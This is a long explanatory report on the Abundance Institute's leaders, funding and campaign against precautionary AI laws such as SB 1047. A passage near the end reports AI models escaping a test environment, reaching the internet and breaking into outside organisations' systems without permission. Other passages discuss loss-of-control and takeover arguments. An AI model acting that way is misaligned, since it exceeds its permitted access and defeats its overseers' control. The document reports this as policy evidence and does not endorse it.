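# The Abundance Institute: its leaders and its campaign against precautionary AI regulation

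## Who runs the Abundance Institute, and who pays for it?

The Abundance Institute is a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and new sources of energy. It campaigns against laws that its staff believe would hold these technologies back. Christopher Koopman founded it and is its chief executive. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, heads its work on AI policy. The institute opposes state laws on the most capable AI models and wants Congress to override them with a federal law.

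The Abundance Institute wrote on its website in November 2024, "Fear is costing us our future." It therefore aims to develop talent, support a community of founders and "optimists", shape policy before a technology becomes mainstream, and turn public opinion from pessimism to optimism. Its staff write for newspapers, make videos, hold events and visit state capitols to influence both public opinion and the law.

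The Abundance Institute comes from the free-market side of American politics and is older than *Abundance* (March 2025), in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson urge American liberals to put technology at the centre of their plans. The institute is distinct from the centre-left "abundance" movement linked with the two journalists, although *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), by critics at the Revolving Door Project, counts left-of-centre and conservative groups as parts of one movement.

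Precautionary regulation restricts a technology, or requires approval for it, before anyone has shown harm, because lawmakers think harm is possible. The institute's supporters would call SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models, precautionary. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which anyone may build and sell a new technology without prior approval, and the law intervenes once harm appears.

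Ex ante rules, such as licensing and compulsory safety tests, apply before a company releases a product, while ex post rules, such as liability and fraud law, apply after the product causes harm. Ex ante rules can still be light. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan before launch is much less restrictive than a requirement to get a regulator's permission to launch. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It matters here because most American AI law so far has come from the states.

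### Koopman, Chilson and their colleagues

Koopman trained as a lawyer and made his name at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He was a senior research fellow and directed its technology policy programme, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's biography *Christopher Koopman*. *Forbes* put him on its "30 Under 30" list for law and policy in 2016. In 2018 he moved to Utah to help launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research centre at Utah State University, where he became executive director. In 2021 Governor Spencer Cox appointed him to a four-year term on Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission.

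In the University of Utah's article *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, Koopman says that after years of research on technology policy, he asked himself whether he wanted to keep observing problems or fix them. He presents the institute as the result of "several of us" deciding to fix them. His model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which he says grew explosively because nobody regulated it.

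Chilson has two degrees in computer science and a law degree, and worked at the telecommunications law firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's biography *Neil Chilson*. He then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, who became its acting chairman, and later served as chief technologist. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* gives that title as acting chief technologist. He worked on the economics of privacy and on blockchain. The FTC does much of its consumer protection work by bringing cases against companies that it believes have already broken a general law. Someone who spent years there could easily come to prefer ex post rules, though nothing shows that Chilson acquired his preference there.

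Chilson went from the FTC to Stand Together, the philanthropic network of Charles Koch, the billionaire behind the oil-refining and manufacturing group Koch, Inc. He was its senior research fellow for technology and innovation, then a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity before moving to the institute. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* calls him a founding member. *About Neil* (2025), the biography submitted for a House of Representatives hearing that April, describes his task as creating the political and cultural conditions in which AI and other new technologies can thrive.

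In November 2024 the institute named eleven staff and twelve outside fellows on its website. Besides Chilson, those whose work touched AI and energy were:

- Taylor Barkley, director of public policy
- Josh Smith, energy policy lead
- Eli Dourado, chief economist
- Richard Evans, senior economist
- Logan Whitehair, researcher

The list dates from the institute's early days, and other people may hold some of these posts now. An undated ITIF profile, *Taylor Barkley*, lists Barkley as director of public policy, and another undated profile, IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith*, lists Smith as energy policy lead. The institute's work on AI and energy overlaps. Chilson and Smith wrote its submission to the federal government on a national AI plan, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson and Smith, 2025). Smith also wrote an article on AI's energy demands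 with Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute. The Revolving Door Project cites that article as a sign of the abundance movement's closeness to the AI industry.

The staff want faster approval of almost all energy projects. Koopman and Dourado argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that small nuclear reactors should be exempt from much of the current licensing process. Koopman and Smith proposed "American Abundance Zones" in the *New York Post*, which would be areas of federal land approved in advance for solar farms, reactors, wind turbines and batteries. The fellows are mostly academics, including Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida, John Villasenor of UCLA and the Berkeley business scholar David Teece. Louis Anslow of Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about new technologies, was also a fellow.

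At least four of the eleven staff (Koopman, Chilson, Smith and Whitehair) had come from the Center for Growth and Opportunity. The center's *Logan Whitehair* records Whitehair's earlier post there. The institute looks much like an offshoot of the center, with the same people in several of the main posts and more emphasis on campaigning.

Both 2023 and 2024 circulate as the Abundance Institute's founding year. Its LinkedIn page gives 2024, and two other records fit that date. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of tax filings, lists a single return, for 2024. *Derek Johnson*, a profile on The Org, a site that compiles company organisation charts, lists Johnson as joining the institute's board in April 2024. But "founded" on a LinkedIn page could refer to incorporation, recognition of tax exemption or public launch, which can happen at different times. If the institute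 incorporated in 2023 and opened in 2024, that would explain the two dates. The safer date for the start of real activity is 2024, since a nonprofit with substantial income in 2023 would normally have filed an earlier return.

### The University of Utah partnership

Koopman had already run one policy centre that carried a public university's name. In March 2025, the University of Utah (2025) announced an affiliation agreement that gives the institute office space at the university and the official name "Abundance Institute at the University of Utah".

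In its article on the partnership, the university lists credibility first among its other contributions, followed by access to researchers whose work has run into regulatory obstacles and chances to publicise fields in which the university may be emerging as a leader. The institute contributes its knowledge of policy. They plan to advise on the barriers that keep new technologies off the market and to share knowledge about the "true risks and rewards" of those technologies, beginning with AI and energy. Deseret News connected the deal with university president Taylor Randall's ambition to make the university a top-ten public institution with "unsurpassed societal impact".

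Koopman's main example was electricity. He said permits for a new power plant take five to fifteen years on average, and he expects AI to grow much faster than plants can be approved. This is why the institute, which is known for its views on AI law, puts so much effort into power plants.

The university calls the institute independent, and neither the announcement nor the article mentions payments between the two. Still, someone who sees the new name under an op-ed or at the top of written testimony could reasonably mistake the institute for a university research department. The announced terms don't require academic review of its publications, so the name is evidence of little beyond an affiliation.

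### The money

The institute is an American 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are tax-deductible. It may lobby within limits but may not support candidates for office. Civic Intelligence lists its 2024 revenue as $7,096,663 and its assets as $1,532,853.

Those two figures also give a rough minimum for the institute's spending. Subtracting the money it had left at the end of the year from the money it took in shows that it spent at least $5.56 million, unless it began the year in debt. It spent more if it began with money in hand or ended the year owing any. The University of Utah counted a team of twelve the following spring, so the minimum comes to about $460,000 per person. Salaries alone would rarely account for that much, so a good share probably went to fellows, events, media work or outside contractors.

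The directory gives only the totals. The institute's Form 990, the yearly tax return of a US nonprofit, should list its spending by category, officers' pay and directors' names. It is filed under employer number 93-2592059. Even the complete form probably wouldn't show who funds the institute, because the public version usually omits donors' names.

The institute has described its backers only in general terms. On its donation page, *Abundance Institute*, it credits "the support of optimistic people like you" and promises to use gifts to help startups, entrepreneurs, innovators and policymakers. Small donors may well contribute, but a new organisation seldom raises seven million dollars without a few large donors. Koopman was more specific about whom he serves, telling the university that the institute speaks for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". That is a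 claim about whose interests the staff have in mind, and a large company can still pay for such work and gain from it.

Journalists and critics have been more willing to say who backs the institute, but with little evidence. *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), an article about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, called the institute "tech-backed." In it, Chilson rated the ban's chances as good. The article named no company that had given the institute money, so the label remains unproven. The article also reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the label may rest only on the institute sharing their position.

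The LittleSis database entry *Neil Chilson* describes the institute as "Koch-backed", also without citing a grant. The circumstantial evidence for this link is much stronger, though, and most of it concerns Derek Johnson. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Derek Johnson*, he is executive director of Stand Together Trust, the Koch network's grant-making body, and chairs the board of the center, which Koopman and Chilson came from. The Org also lists him on the boards of the Abundance Institute and, from November 2024, the Charles Koch Foundation.

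Johnson probably has a seat on the institute's board, though no tax filing yet confirms it. The Org and LinkedIn each list him among the institute's people. The Org is not entirely reliable, since it dates his leadership of the Trust from 2022, while ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*, a digest of the Trust's returns, lists him as executive director in the 2021 return.

Stand Together has also helped the institute recruit staff. In April 2026 it advertised a full-time job there under the title *KAP - Energy Policy Analyst - Abundance Institute* (Stand Together, 2026). The initials probably stand for the Koch Associate Program, through which the network places people with nonprofits. The analyst would work on state energy reforms, write testimony and represent the institute at coalition meetings. It is unclear from the advertisement who pays the salary.

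Career histories are weaker evidence of who funds the institute. Chilson worked for Stand Together, and Koopman for the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation, as DeSmog, a news site critical of the fossil fuel industry, reported in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. But people with free-market views tend to work at free-market institutions, and a former employer is not necessarily a current donor. Shared opinions are weaker evidence too. Americans for Prosperity, the political group that Koch created, told the federal government in March 2025 that state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology", which is close to the institute's own view. DeSmog also points to a commercial interest, since Koch, Inc. has begun to build data centres.

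The Koch network therefore probably funds the institute, but this is undocumented. The Trust's head sits on the young nonprofit's board and chairs the board of a center that supplied some of its staff, so it would be odd if the Trust, a large grant-maker, gave it nothing. The Trust could easily afford a gift, since its 2024 expenses were $158.7 million, more than twenty times the institute's revenue. ProPublica lists the Trust's totals and officers but not its grantees. Any direct gift to the institute should appear in the schedule of grants attached to the Trust's full return. A gift from a technology company might never appear in a public filing.

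## What does the institute say about AI risk, and how well do its arguments stand up?

The institute's arguments deserve to be judged on their merits, whatever its donors' interests. Chilson makes most of them, in testimony to Congress, a submission to the White House and a book review. The written testimony and the submission carry a note that the views are their authors' own, but they are a good guide to the institute's position because Chilson runs its AI policy work.

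### Are the worst harms speculative?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry in an emergency. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, told a House subcommittee that "there is no emergency here". The order listed fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and weak competition, which Chilson considered mostly familiar problems that Congress could handle by ordinary legislation. The order also listed dangers from biotechnology and cyberattacks. Chilson's only response to these was that the Act covers a different danger, a shortage of supplies for national defence. That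 may be legally correct, but it doesn't address how likely the attacks are.

A year later, Chilson and Smith based a test on this scepticism. They wanted the White House to review every proposed federal AI rule, asking whether it reduces "empirical and significant risks" and which useful applications it might delay. A rule against a harm nobody has yet observed would nearly always fail this test, even if the harm would be terrible.

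An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, recommends the opposite test when nobody can quantify the costs and benefits. Under this test, called "maximin", policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of a safety rule is slower growth, and the worst result of having no rule is a catastrophe, they would choose the rule.

But maximin's recommendation depends heavily on which outcomes people consider. Chilson and Smith warn that China will take the lead in AI if the United States slows down. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe could use maximin to argue against the same rule.

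*Radical Optionality*, an essay that argues for early government action, offers a more modest reply. It accepts the Abundance Institute's point that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies "in a way that does more good than harm". Even so, the Institute for Law & AI describes the case for preserving governments' options as overwhelming for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. Preserving options demands much less than a ban. The argument for it also exposes the main gap in the wait-for-harm approach, which works only if society survives its mistakes well enough to learn from them.

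### Does existing law reach the real harms?

At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Chilson said that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and safety already hold AI companies accountable. He wants regulators to deal with the uses of software and leave general software development alone. For example, the rules for cars and medical devices already cover the software in them.

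Chilson and Smith argue that a general-purpose model poses "no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". They therefore think liability should fall mainly on deployers (the companies that build products on a model) and on people who misuse it. They cite New York's law on deepfakes, which targets people who make and spread harmful fakes rather than the developers of image models.

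The medical example supports ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs. American regulators must approve or clear many medical devices before anyone may sell them, so a rule can be both ex ante and specific to a use. Chilson's argument for regulating uses therefore doesn't show that regulators should wait until harm occurs.

Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that the leading AI companies are under great pressure to outpace each other and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a company only if it expects to pay damages. Yet Chilson and Smith propose a law that would limit developers' liability for damage that other people do with their models. The institute can't easily cite existing liability as the reason to have no new rules while asking Congress to reduce that liability.

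They argue that developers cannot foresee every use, and that fear of lawsuits would make them restrict useful models. This is persuasive when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, but much less so when a developer releases a model even though its own tests have revealed a danger.

### Do safety rules protect big companies?

On 2 April 2025, Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that AI has plenty of competition and that overregulation is the biggest threat to it. He described AI as a stack of layers, running from chips and cloud computing through models to applications, with companies competing hard in each. His figures included:

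- 2,011 companies on a 2024 industry map of AI and data businesses, 578 of them new since 2023
- 11 developers that reached the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023
- a share of about 30% for Amazon, the leader in cloud computing, down from 33%
- $131.5 billion of venture capital for AI startups in 2024

These figures show that many companies are entering the business. They are weaker evidence about market power, because thousands of application makers can depend on a few model developers, who depend on one chipmaker. Chilson acknowledged that Nvidia dominates in chips but said this was because the company was first and most innovative.

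The market of late 2026 mostly fits his view of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's. Chilson also correctly expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spread advanced capabilities widely. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with abilities similar to those of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, and that such models are easier to modify and weaponise. So the competition that Chilson welcomes also makes a dangerous model harder to control after release, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

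The top of the AI market still has only a few companies, and fear of AI could reduce that number. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos at launch, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns in its title that the episode could concentrate control of AI.

Chilson supports his claim that regulation would reduce competition by citing George Stigler, an economist who argued in 1971 that established companies often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. Both points apply well to rules that cover every AI developer, but less well to laws on frontier models, which usually exempt developers below a high threshold of spending or computing power. Meta's support for a ban on state AI laws also fits Stigler's theory poorly, since a large company that expected those laws to protect it would have little reason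 to oppose them.

Chilson praises the "arms race" between AI companies for giving consumers a stream of better products, but Kolt thinks the same race gives companies a reason to neglect safety. Both effects are plausible, so fierce competition alone doesn't show whether AI needs safety rules.

### What does delay cost?

The hearing on 1 April 2025 covered the economics of AI, data centres and electricity. Chilson told members of the House Oversight Committee that AI could cut traffic accidents by up to 90%, saving nearly 40,000 American lives and $190 billion a year. He also cited productivity gains of up to 43% in some tasks and a global economic impact of $19.9 trillion through 2030.

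These benefits are worth pointing out because people tend to overlook them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes this to loss aversion, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. People hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so a precautionary approach draws their attention to the dangers of a new technology and away from the benefits they forgo without it. For example, people rarely discuss the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner.

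But Chilson's figures are a poor measure of that loss. Forty thousand deaths is roughly America's entire yearly road toll, so self-driving cars would have to replace nearly every human driver to prevent that many. The $19.9 trillion covers AI in general. To measure the loss from a safety rule, one would need to know which products it delays and for how long. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan, for example, would probably do little to delay software that detects cancer.

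The evidence on power plants is more precise. Chilson said that two out of three federal environmental impact statements miss their two-year deadline. Texas connects new plants quickly on the understanding that the grid operator may later limit their output, and Chilson said it added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023, "almost double what other U.S. grids added". But his submission with Smith two weeks earlier gives 15 gigawatts for PJM, the grid that added the second most. Texas therefore added about two-thirds more than PJM, which is impressive but some way short of double.

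Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told the same hearing that forecasters often overestimate demand for electricity. They predicted a surge in the early 2000s, but demand stayed flat for two decades. Slocum feared that households would pay for power plants that nobody needed, and wanted data centres to shift their computing between sites to relieve the grid at busy times.

Forecasts now support Chilson's view of demand, though Slocum's caution still applies. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency also found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, and that not all of them will be built. Either way, someone can support both faster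 permits for power plants and safety rules for AI models.

### The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Chilson discusses extinction risk most fully in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason* of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and popularised the "alignment problem", the challenge of making advanced AI share human values.

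The book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to surpass humans at both. They argue that developers cannot fully specify an AI system's goals because they train it instead of writing every part by hand. In their view, a superintelligent machine whose goals differed even slightly from ours would pursue them relentlessly and eliminate anyone who interfered. They therefore want governments to stop AI research, prohibit anyone from holding more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight, and destroy rogue data centres if necessary. Chilson calls these proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

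He then objects to defining intelligence to include steering. He argues that this makes every intelligent system act on the world by definition, so the argument is circular. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence by what it does, much as one might define an engine, and accepts that other definitions suit other purposes. Its worry about AI comes from a difference between prediction and steering. Good predictors converge on the same answers because there is only one reality to check against, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Making an AI more capable should therefore correct its mistakes about the world without correcting its aims. This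 is a substantive claim and not a tautology, though it remains to be shown that real AI systems steer.

Chilson denies that they do. He writes that language models only predict the next element in a sequence, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional code that engineers can understand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that excellent prediction requires planning, because a system might need to design an experiment, for instance, or decide what to think about next. Chilson counters that a model without those abilities would simply predict less well, and that a weather model able to run experiments still couldn't control the weather.

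This is the weakest step in the review. It is fair for a system that only predicts, but AI companies now reward language models for completing tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the trained network and not in readable code.

Chilson next argues that markets predict and steer, and have brought prosperity although nobody designed them or fully understands them. The supplement accepts that the stock market predicts, but only in the narrow domain of share prices. Markets also run on the choices of people with ordinary human needs, which an AI system might not share. Chilson does show that something can be useful and safe without anyone fully understanding it, but that is little reassurance about a general-purpose system with its own aims.

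His most interesting argument is that some systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no shortcut can reveal what they will do before they do it. If economies and ecosystems are like this, even a superintelligence could not foresee all the results of its plans, and the societies around it would resist and adapt. The supplement's example of Stockfish, a chess program, suggests a reply. Stockfish can't predict exactly which moves a human will make, but it can steer the game to checkmate whatever they are. An AI system would need only to handle uncertainty better than its opponents. But the real world is far messier than chess, and nobody knows how large that advantage would be.

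Chilson also argues that the book's ideas do damage. He writes that Yudkowsky may have sped up the development he now condemns, and that talk of inevitable extinction could concentrate power or invite terrorism. There is some evidence for both claims. Transformer's *Book Review* describes Yudkowsky's warnings as "intoxicating" and mentions a young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. *On AI Doom* recounts a 2026 attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which a Molotov cocktail got no further than a driveway gate, and links the attacker to a belief in near-certain extinction. These are good reasons to talk about the risk carefully, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong.

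Like Chilson, Collier finds the book weak. In *More Was Possible*, Collier calls it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work and complains that they never fully explain some of their premises. But Yudkowsky and Soares hold an extreme position, and refuting it does little to weaken the case for moderate regulation. A legislator needs only a realistic chance of a serious accident to justify safety tests. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence but thinks the attempt could be harmful.

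### Optimism and old scares

The Abundance Institute treats pessimism as a problem in its own right. On its website, it asks how different today's discussions of AI would be "if we had started better conversations 10 years earlier". Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow, writes in The Fulcrum that optimism is "something we have to create and sustain", and that the easiest way to begin is by challenging "prophets of doom". Frazier argues that people who expect the worst won't build the institutions that could make a new economy work for most of them. That may well be right, but choosing to be optimistic does not make an accident less likely.

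The institute also points to past scares over bicycles, radio and reading in bed that look silly now. Others in the free-market camp argue similarly. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption.

The institute picked these precedents from scares that came to nothing, so they can't show how often warnings are wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) gives examples from both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl, where people minimised or ignored the danger, while the reviewer cites Malthus's prediction of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Some of the false alarms are also ambiguous. Y2K caused so few problems partly because programmers had spent years repairing software, and reading in bed was a real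 fire hazard when people read by candlelight near curtains.

Leaded petrol is the hardest case for the institute. Public health scientists warned about it in 1925, but the United States did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. Lawsuits helped little in the meantime, because no family could easily trace a child's lead exposure to one company. The bicycle is a good precedent for AI products that fail visibly and hurt few people at a time, but a bad one for harms that build up unseen or spread faster than anyone can respond.

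### The evidence of 2026

Chilson's review in Reason lists cybersecurity among AI's "real risks", so it is a fair test of the claim that the gravest dangers are speculative. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April alarmed many specialists. Walden (2026), a former acting national cyber director, warned about the model in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready*. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to view Mythos as a warning about losing control of AI instead of misuse. The Stimson Center said Mythos had moved AI risk "from theory to reality" for many people, but also that the debate had taken on "an edge of panic".

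Small Wars Journal reports that on 22 July OpenAI indicated that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they are very hard to reconcile with Chilson's description, six months earlier, of language models as "prediction without steering".

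In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what the models can do under these conditions, but not how they would fare against an alert security team.

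*Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* also offers encouraging evidence. Saxe argues from long experience in the industry that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. Hired testers were getting into company systems alarmingly often well before modern AI, so defenders badly needed better tools for finding their own weaknesses.

Both sides can cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck. By mid-November, the number of software flaws recorded for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The steady share suggests that attackers never use most of the newly found flaws. But the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about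 1,400.

It is therefore no longer fair to call break-ins by AI systems acting without instructions "speculative", though the word is still fair for human extinction. Chilson (2026) restated his position on 8 April in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, praising a White House plan that would keep general tort law in force. He objected to new state laws that "target AI developers for harms caused by third parties". That objection does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because no third party had misused the model and OpenAI was still testing it. Chilson was writing before the July break-ins, and neither he nor Koopman is known to have commented on them or changed position since.

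## What did it do about SB 1047 and other state AI laws?

In 2024, Chilson was already arguing that developers should not be held responsible for what other people do with their models. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for some of those uses.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill for models slightly more powerful than those then on the market. It covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to:

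- write, publish and follow a safety and security plan
- take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- be able to shut down every copy under its control
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026

The state attorney general would have enforced these duties. If a developer broke the rules and harm followed, the attorney general could seek damages and a fine in proportion to the cost of training, according to the *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a careless developer before anything went wrong.

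Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, a higher standard than reasonable care, and anyone who lied to the state about a model could have faced prosecution for perjury. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have supervised developers. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury clause, lowered the standard and replaced the agency with a smaller Board of Frontier Models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of that month.

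### What the institute's staff signed

In June 2024, Chilson and Barkley signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) to Wiener and the legislature, giving their job titles. The letter was written on behalf of "organizations and individuals", so it is unclear whether the Abundance Institute signed as a body or only two of its staff did. The institute was not among the eight groups behind NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent in August.

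In September five of its staff signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. They were Chilson, Barkley, Andy Kidd, Kayla Harris and a researcher listed only as "Logan", presumably Whitehair. The letter had 228 signatures by mid-month, including many from startup founders and engineers and one from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

### How well the objections fitted the final bill

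The June letter complained that developers would have to "guarantee", even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Its target was the "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could show in advance that a model would not be dangerous. The complaint overstated the bill even in June, because the exemption was optional and a developer without it could still train a model under a safety plan. The final text had no such exemption. The letter's warning about criminal liability was also much weaker once the perjury clause was gone.

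The complaint about liability for other people's misuse still applied to the final bill, which covered "enabling" a catastrophe. Chilson's point that developers can't foresee every use is weaker here, because SB 1047 dealt only with extreme harms, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already named chemical and biological weapons as possible dangers of their models.

The signatories also feared that the cost of compliance would drive AI companies out of California. They objected to safety guidance from several sources and to fees for the Frontier Model Division. Supporters replied that a company able to spend $100 million on training one model could afford a safety plan. Leaving the state would also have gained companies little, because the bill would have applied to those doing business in California wherever they had their offices. The amendments removed the division from the bill, but Hyperdimensional,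 a newsletter by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, argued that it survived "in all but name" because the new board could still issue guidelines that would become rules.

The letter's best objection was to the $100 million threshold, which stayed in the bill. Computing gets cheaper quickly, so a rival could train an equally capable model six months later for less than the threshold and escape regulation. The threshold exempted small companies, as its supporters intended, but cost is a poor measure of danger and gets less reliable each year.

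The amendments partly addressed the objections of the institute's side on open-source models. An early version of the shutdown duty would have made it very risky to release an open model, because it extended to downloaded copies. The final duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener also pointed to a new rule that made anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a model (training it further) responsible for the result. But below that sum the original developer remained responsible, and stripping out a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. The bill would therefore still have discouraged the release of the most powerful open models, and whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous those models are.

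In a personal message added to the September letter, Chilson predicted that the "reasonable care" standard would freeze safety practices, because a company's lawyers would find it safest "to do exactly what everyone else is doing". He expected a "monoculture" in which nobody tried a new safety method for fear of being sued.

This clever argument applied to the final text, but reasonable care is also the standard in ordinary negligence law, which Chilson wants to keep. If the standard freezes safety practices under SB 1047, it should freeze them under existing law too. Courts also don't automatically excuse a company for following common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugboat owners supplied them. SB 1047 also left room for different methods, because each developer would have written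 its own safety plan.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message, quoted by Roll Call (2024), that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

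Governor Newsom and the institute both disliked the threshold, and Newsom's interest in where a system is used resembles Chilson's preference for regulating uses instead of models. But a law that misses dangerous small models needs to be broader or better targeted, and the institute wanted neither. Newsom also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", which Mowshowitz found hard to reconcile with a veto, because the bill's main requirement was to adopt and follow safety protocols.

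There is no evidence that the institute, then a few months old, affected the outcome. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Members of Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also lobbied against it, and Newsom announced alongside the veto that Li would help California work out what to do next. Five of the 228 names on the open letter came from the institute. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, quoted the June letter and credited three other organisations "and more".

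### California again, New York and Colorado

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. California State Assembly staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor". It doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, or make developers liable for other people's misuse, so most of the 2024 objections don't apply to it.

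The institute opposes SB 53 anyway. The clearest sign is *AI* (Barkley, 2025), slides that Barkley presented to a committee of Montana legislators that November. They list SB 53 among state policies "not to follow", along with New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's AI Act and "hundreds more". The slides don't give reasons for the individual choices, but they call for laws that "solve an actual problem". If the institute rejects even a duty to publish a safety plan, its objections to SB 1047 went beyond the clauses its staff criticised. It is unclear how hard the institute fought SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

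Its activity is better documented in New York. On 12 May 2025 Chilson signed a letter to the state's legislative leaders, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). According to a footnote, his affiliation was given for identification only, so the institute did not sign. The RAISE Act was another bill on frontier models, and the signatories objected to its yearly independent audits, its liability for misuse by third parties and its fines tied to a company's spending on computing. They also asked why, if large models are dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's own university computing project. That is a fair question, but if the exemption is unjustified, that is a reason to remove it rather than drop the bill.

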